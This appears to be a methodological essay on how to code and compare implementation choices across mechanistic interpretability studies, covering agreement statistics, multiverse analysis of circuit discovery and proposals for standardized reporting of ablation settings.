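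The system agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it couldn't see the code or couldn't run it. This comparison overstates how much coders gain from running code, because some of the checks test whether the code runs at all. A coder who needs to know whether a team used zeros or means can often find out by reading the code. The work is still slow, since the experts took 2.2 hours per project. At that rate, two coders would need about 130 hours in total for 30 projects. Programs that extract method details from papers can draft the entries, but someone has to check them.

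If a study doesn't state a choice, coders should write "not reported". If the choice doesn't arise, they should write "not applicable". A team that replaces activations with zeros, for example, doesn't need a second prompt to take activations from. Neither entry means that the study differs from the others. Suppose that four of ten papers use means, two use zeros and four don't say:

| How to treat the four silent papers | Matching pairs | Agreement |
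|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Count "not reported" as an option of its own | 13 of 45 | 29% |
| Assume that all four used means | 29 of 45 | 64% |
| Assume that each used a different third option | 7 of 45 | 16% |

The second row is wrong because it counts six pairs of papers as agreeing when neither paper reports the relevant detail. The true figure must lie between those in the last two rows, and better reporting would narrow that range.

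Coders can't fill in the missing entries from reporting checklists. The checklist in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) includes a question about whether the paper specifies all training and test details. The answer is "NA" because the researchers trained no model, although under the checklist's rules "NA" is only for papers without experiments. Even from a "yes", coders would learn only that the details are somewhere in the paper.

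Two coders should work independently and then compare their tables. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they agree beyond chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of entries on which the coders disagree, and $D_e$ is the share on which they would disagree if someone shuffled all their entries at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose the coders agree on 90 of 100 papers. If half of all entries are "mean" and half are "zero", shuffled entries would disagree 50% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80. If 90% of the entries are "mean", shuffled entries would disagree only 18% of the time, and alpha falls to 0.44. (Both figures leave out a small correction for sample size.)

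Alpha measures agreement between the coders, not between the papers' implementations. Two coders could reach an alpha of 1 by agreeing that seven papers use seven different specifications. A low alpha suggests that the table is not yet reliable, often because the coding rules are too vague.

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims by having two people code 30 papers with the same written rules. The coders agreed on the kind of claim an abstract makes for 80% of papers (alpha = 0.57), but agreed on whether a paper discloses its assumptions for only 57% (alpha = 0.14). They differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu take the low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers don't state their assumptions clearly. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts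 and publication details, so the low alpha may also reflect how little information they had.

### Seven ablation studies, scored

The seven circuit studies that Miller and colleagues classified form 21 pairs, few enough to score by hand. Two of the studies used different settings to find and evaluate a circuit, so the scoring here uses the evaluation settings throughout.

| Choice | How the seven studies divide | Matching pairs | Effective number of variants |
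|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | 3 heads and MLPs, 2 heads, 1 heads and neurons, 1 layers | 4 | 3.3 |
| Component | 4 nodes, 2 paths, 1 edges | 7 | 2.3 |
| Value inserted | 3 clean, 3 corrupted, 1 mean | 6 | 2.6 |
| Token positions | 4 all, 3 specific | 9 | 2.0 |
| Direction | 4 corrupt, 3 restore | 9 | 2.0 |
| Set | 4 everything else, 3 circuit | 9 | 2.0 |
| Full specification | 7 different | 0 | 7.0 |

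The pairs match on 44 of 126 choices, or 35%.

The last column shows how many equally common variants would produce the same concentration. If $p_i$ is the share of studies that use variant $i$, the effective number is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

For granularity, the shares are 3/7, 2/7, 1/7 and 1/7, so the effective number of variants is 49/15, or about 3.3. This is slightly below the four variants in use because some are more common than others. For full specifications, the effective number is 7, the maximum possible with seven studies, so a larger collection could well produce a higher one.

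In this table, all three studies that restore a clean signal act on the circuit, and all four that corrupt a clean run act on everything outside it. The score therefore counts one decision twice, once as direction and once as set. Counting it once leaves 35 matches out of 105, or 33%. The inserted value also depends on this decision, because a study that restores a clean signal has to insert clean activations.

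This overlap could mislead someone looking for schools of practice. Studies with the same direction match on 63% of the six choices, and studies with opposite directions match on 14%. Excluding direction, set and value changes these figures to 37% and 28%, and the remaining gap means little with so few studies.

Whether any two studies match completely also depends on a coding rule. The gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues and the Python documentation study by Heimersheim and Janiak differ only in granularity, because one examined heads and neurons and the other only heads. If coders counted any shared unit as a match, these two studies would match completely. If coders followed the appendix in Miller and colleagues' paper instead of its table for the documentation study, direction and set would each have 11 matching pairs instead of 9.

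None of these figures estimates how much researchers in the field agree, because Miller and colleagues picked the seven studies, which date from 2020 to 2023, rather than drawing them at random from a larger literature.

### Weighting the choices

A plain count treats every choice as equally important. A weighted score multiplies each choice's match rate $m_k$ by a weight $w_k$, with weights that add up to 1:

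$$A = \sum_k w_k\, m_k$$

The seven studies agree on 29% if granularity gets half the weight and the other five choices share the rest, and on 38% if token positions get half instead. The weights should reflect how much each choice changes the result, which researchers can learn only by varying the choices on the same model and data.

Researchers can begin by changing one implementation choice at a time from a fixed starting point. The range of values they test affects the measured agreement. Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of the noise in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found that the overlap between circuits was most erratic near 0.2, which they would have missed if they had tested only 1, 2 and 5.

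Changing one choice at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of choices, so the next step is to vary them jointly. Psychologists call this multiverse analysis. Steegen and colleagues proposed it in 2016 for data-processing choices, and *IPMAN* (2026) describes a broader current usage that also includes statistical choices. Simonsohn and colleagues published a closely related method, specification-curve analysis, in 2020. Researchers using it sort all the results from lowest to highest and mark below each one the options that produced it. A reader can then see whether, for instance, all the high results come from one metric.

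Such an analysis should exclude some combinations. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that some are invalid or redundant, and that the specifications must share an estimand. Otherwise, their results may differ because they answer different questions. Noising and denoising, for example, would need separate analyses. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) adds that researchers should include only specifications that someone is prepared to defend. The study applied this rule to three well-known multiverses from social science. It upheld one verdict that a finding was fragile, reversed another, and traced a notorious instability in the third to specifications that no stated assumption justified.

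In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) applied the approach to circuits, searching GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John circuit with 15,840 specifications. Each specification was a combination of options in the software library that Miller and colleagues had released. A fixed program then turned the circuits into short statements of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and is spread over many components. Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. Two specifications drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time.

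To find each choice's influence, Mahale compared only specifications that shared one option, and measured how much disagreement remained:

| Choice held fixed | Disagreement that remains | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% | 13.8 |
| Ablation operator | 70.1% | 3.0 |
| Search objective | 70.2% | 3.0 |
| Size threshold | 70.7% | 2.5 |
| Corruption | 70.9% | 2.2 |
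| Prompt variant | 72.3% | 0.8 |
| Seed (which prompts are sampled) | 73.1% | 0.1 |

These reductions could serve as weights. The metric would get 54% of the total weight and the seed less than 1%, so two papers that differ only in their seed would count as nearly identical. But the reductions add up to only about 25 points, while fixing all seven choices would remove all 73. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to come from combinations of choices, which separate weights for each choice can't represent.

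The weights also depend on the result being analysed. When Mahale analysed circuit size instead of the statements, the metric accounted for 0.7% of the variance, and the combination of ablation operator and corruption accounted for 78.8%. A standards body that looked only at circuit size would regulate the ablation operator and leave most of the disagreement between statements unresolved.

Circuit size causes another problem because the search determines it, rather than the researcher, and it ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the disagreement between statements fell from 73.2% to 27.5%, a larger drop than for any of the seven choices. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 42.3% of the time, so the circuits found by the search do agree more often than random ones. Without the control for size, random circuits appeared more consistent than the real ones.

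Mahale's figures come from one task in one small model. The specifications that produced statements also overrepresent some metrics, because one of the four yielded a circuit almost every time and another only 22% of the time. Mahale calls the 73.2% a lower bound for the field because the library lacks some options that researchers use, but adding those options could just as well lower the figure, if they produced the most common statement.

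Other methods have too many choices for a complete grid. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of safety benchmarks, lists 29 analytic choices, which would allow more than 500 million specifications with only two options each. Its main curve varies three choices in 18 specifications, and an exploratory curve varies nine in 384. Researchers have to decide which choices to vary before they know the weights, so a first round of one-at-a-time tests is useful even though it misses combinations.

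### Comparing the results

The right measure of agreement between results depends on the kind of result:

| Result of each variant | Measure | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| a list of heads or edges | Jaccard index | how important each item is |
| a ranking | Spearman's correlation | how large the effects are |
| a direction, such as safer or less safe | share of comparisons with the same sign | how large the effects are |
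| scores for many items under several variants | generalizability coefficient | a shift that affects every item equally |

Each measure needs a comparison with chance. If two circuits each have $k$ edges drawn at random from $E$, their expected Jaccard index is roughly

$$\frac{k}{2E-k}$$

In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, the overlap expected by chance is 0.003 for two circuits of 200 edges and 0.18 for two circuits of 10,000. An overlap of 0.14 would therefore be far above chance for the smaller circuits but below chance for the larger ones. Mahale's circuits had an average overlap of 0.14 and a median of 0.04, but they varied so much in size that neither figure can be compared with a single chance level.

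Circuits can also appear to behave alike by chance. Mahale recorded which sentences each circuit got right, and two circuits were typically both right or both wrong on 60% of them. Two unrelated circuits that were each right on 73% of sentences would agree about as often, because $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 \approx 0.61$. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. The circuits had similar accuracy, but they were hardly more likely to succeed on the same sentences than unrelated circuits would be.

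Whether two implementations find effects with the same sign is a weak test of agreement, but failing it is serious. Gringras used a language model to judge responses, then checked how the results would have changed under a rule that looks for refusal keywords. The rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Effects close to zero can change sign by chance, so a count of matching signs should list them separately.

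The generalizability coefficient estimates whether a ranking of items would survive a change of variant. Noël calculated it for the experiment in which six dictionaries measured the same features. Let $v_a$ be the variance between features, $v_{ab}$ the variance from the interaction between feature and dictionary, and $v_e$ the remaining variance. The coefficient is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_{ab} + v_e/n}$$

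Noël defines $n$ as the number of dictionaries. The formula makes more sense if $n$ is the number of tokens at which a dictionary measures each feature, because averaging over several dictionaries would shrink $v_{ab}$ as well. Both numbers were six in this experiment, so the results are the same under either definition.

Suppose $v_a$ is 0.40, $v_{ab}$ is 0.08 and $v_e$ is 0.48. The coefficient is then 0.40/(0.40 + 0.08 + 0.08) = 0.71. If there were no interaction ($v_{ab}$ = 0) and nothing else changed, it would rise to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.08) = 0.83.

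In Gemma-2-2B, the coefficient was 0.738 when each dictionary measured a feature at its own most active tokens and 0.869 when all six used the same tokens. In Gemma-3-1B, it rose from 0.634 to 0.767. Noël had already shown that using shared tokens shrinks the interaction, and cautions that the higher coefficients follow arithmetically from this and aren't separate evidence. With the other rule for choosing shared tokens, the gain in Gemma-3-1B was only 0.037, and its 95% confidence interval included zero.

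The coefficient also depends on how much the compared items differ. It is high even for a noisy method when the items are very different, because $v_a$ is then large, and low even for a good method when they are nearly alike. The estimate can also be very uncertain when there are few items. Gringras obtained a coefficient of 0.251 for six models on four safety benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval is compatible with both a useless overall safety score and a very good one, and Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to release a model on such a score.

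### Missing settings and copied defaults

Missing code limits all of these measures. If coders can't find a setting in the paper and the code is missing, they can only record it as "not reported". In more than 90% of the projects that Bai and colleagues examined, their system found at least one failure of reproducibility, such as missing files or code that didn't run. This figure is not an estimate for published research, because AI agents carried out most of the projects and a single failure in any of three runs was enough for a project to count. But human-written projects had similar problems.

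Researchers can still find out how much the missing settings could matter. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) suggests giving AI analysts everything a publication states and having them repeat the analysis many times. Each run fills the gaps differently, so the spread of the results shows how much the publication left open. If all the analysts run on the same language model, though, they may fill gaps the same way, which would make the spread too small.

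Human researchers share habits too, often through software. Méloux and colleagues used the default settings of the EAP-IG library unless they stated otherwise. Another team that did the same would match them on every setting that neither had thought about. This would make the two sets of results easier to compare, but it wouldn't be evidence that both teams had considered the options and reached the same conclusion.

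Coders can separate copying from judgement by adding columns for the software library, its version, and whether the team left each setting at its default, kept the default for a stated reason, or changed it. Suppose six of ten papers use a library's default and the other four all use different settings. Then 15 of the 45 pairs match, or 33%. If the six papers count as a single decision, because one programmer chose the default for all of them, five decisions remain and none of them match. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first shows how comparable the papers are and the second shows how much independent support a setting has.

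A shared library also limits what a multiverse can contain. Mahale could vary only the options the library offered, and one of its seven search objectives failed every time with a programming error. An option that many researchers would defend can be missing from an analysis because nobody has written the code for it.

This matters for a rule Mahale proposes for regulators. Under the rule, a company would list every defensible specification and could file a statement about its model only if a large share of them, such as 80%, produced it. In the experiment, 41% of specifications produced the most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to early layers, and 28% produced the next most common, which attributed it to late layers. Regulators wouldn't need to decide which specification is right, but a company could pass more easily by listing many near-copies of a favourable one. Mahale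 requires a citation for each option. This limits the problem but doesn't prevent it, because popular defaults have plenty of citations.

### Records that a program can compare

Coders would have much less to do if researchers published their choices in a standard form. Lan and colleagues call for this in their 2026 proposal for auditable interpretability research. They want researchers to report their interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a fixed format from which an auditor could recompute the results. They model this on MIAME, a 2001 standard that specifies what biologists must report about a microarray experiment.

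One proposal has three layers. People would first agree on rules in an editable public document, then translate them into a formal template, and then write programs that check each study against the template. The proposal also includes ten audit steps for activation patching, among them confirming that the corruption changes the model's behaviour, repeating some of the results, and trying other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts. In its worked example, an imaginary medical study passes every check until the auditors replace probability with logit difference. Several components that had been identified as important then turn out to have little or no effect.

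| Part of the proposal | What it would make measurable |
|---|---|
| Fixed reporting format | how many choices two studies share, and how many each leaves blank |
| Tests with other metrics, corruptions and seeds | how much weight each choice deserves |
| Public platform for replications and negative results | how often different teams get the same answer |
| Programs that recompute results | whether the code produces the published figures |

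Lan and colleagues' formula for patching illustrates the need for a fixed format. It has an arrow between the clean and the corrupted activation, and a reader could take it to mean that either one replaces the other. Only the preceding sentence, which mentions restored performance, makes the direction clear. A template with a "direction" field would remove the ambiguity.

They also built a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. In their example, an account of the Mary-and-John circuit passed eight and failed two, because it didn't mention multiple seeds or what happened when components tied for removal. The tool records whether a kind of evidence is present, but not which settings produced it. A study that used patching and one that used ablation would both pass the item on causal tests, so their scorecards couldn't show that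 their methods differed.

Most of the proposal exists only on paper. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no users for the platform yet and no way to enforce the guidelines, and they expect the format to develop gradually. Researchers don't have to wait for it, because a plain line of text like the signatures that SacreBLEU prints would already help. For the published test of the Mary-and-John circuit, it could read:

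`unit=heads; component=node; value=mean; prompts=7 per template; positions=specific; direction=corrupt; set=complement; metric=logit difference; average=ratio of means`

A program could compare this line with one from another study and list the differences in a fraction of a second.
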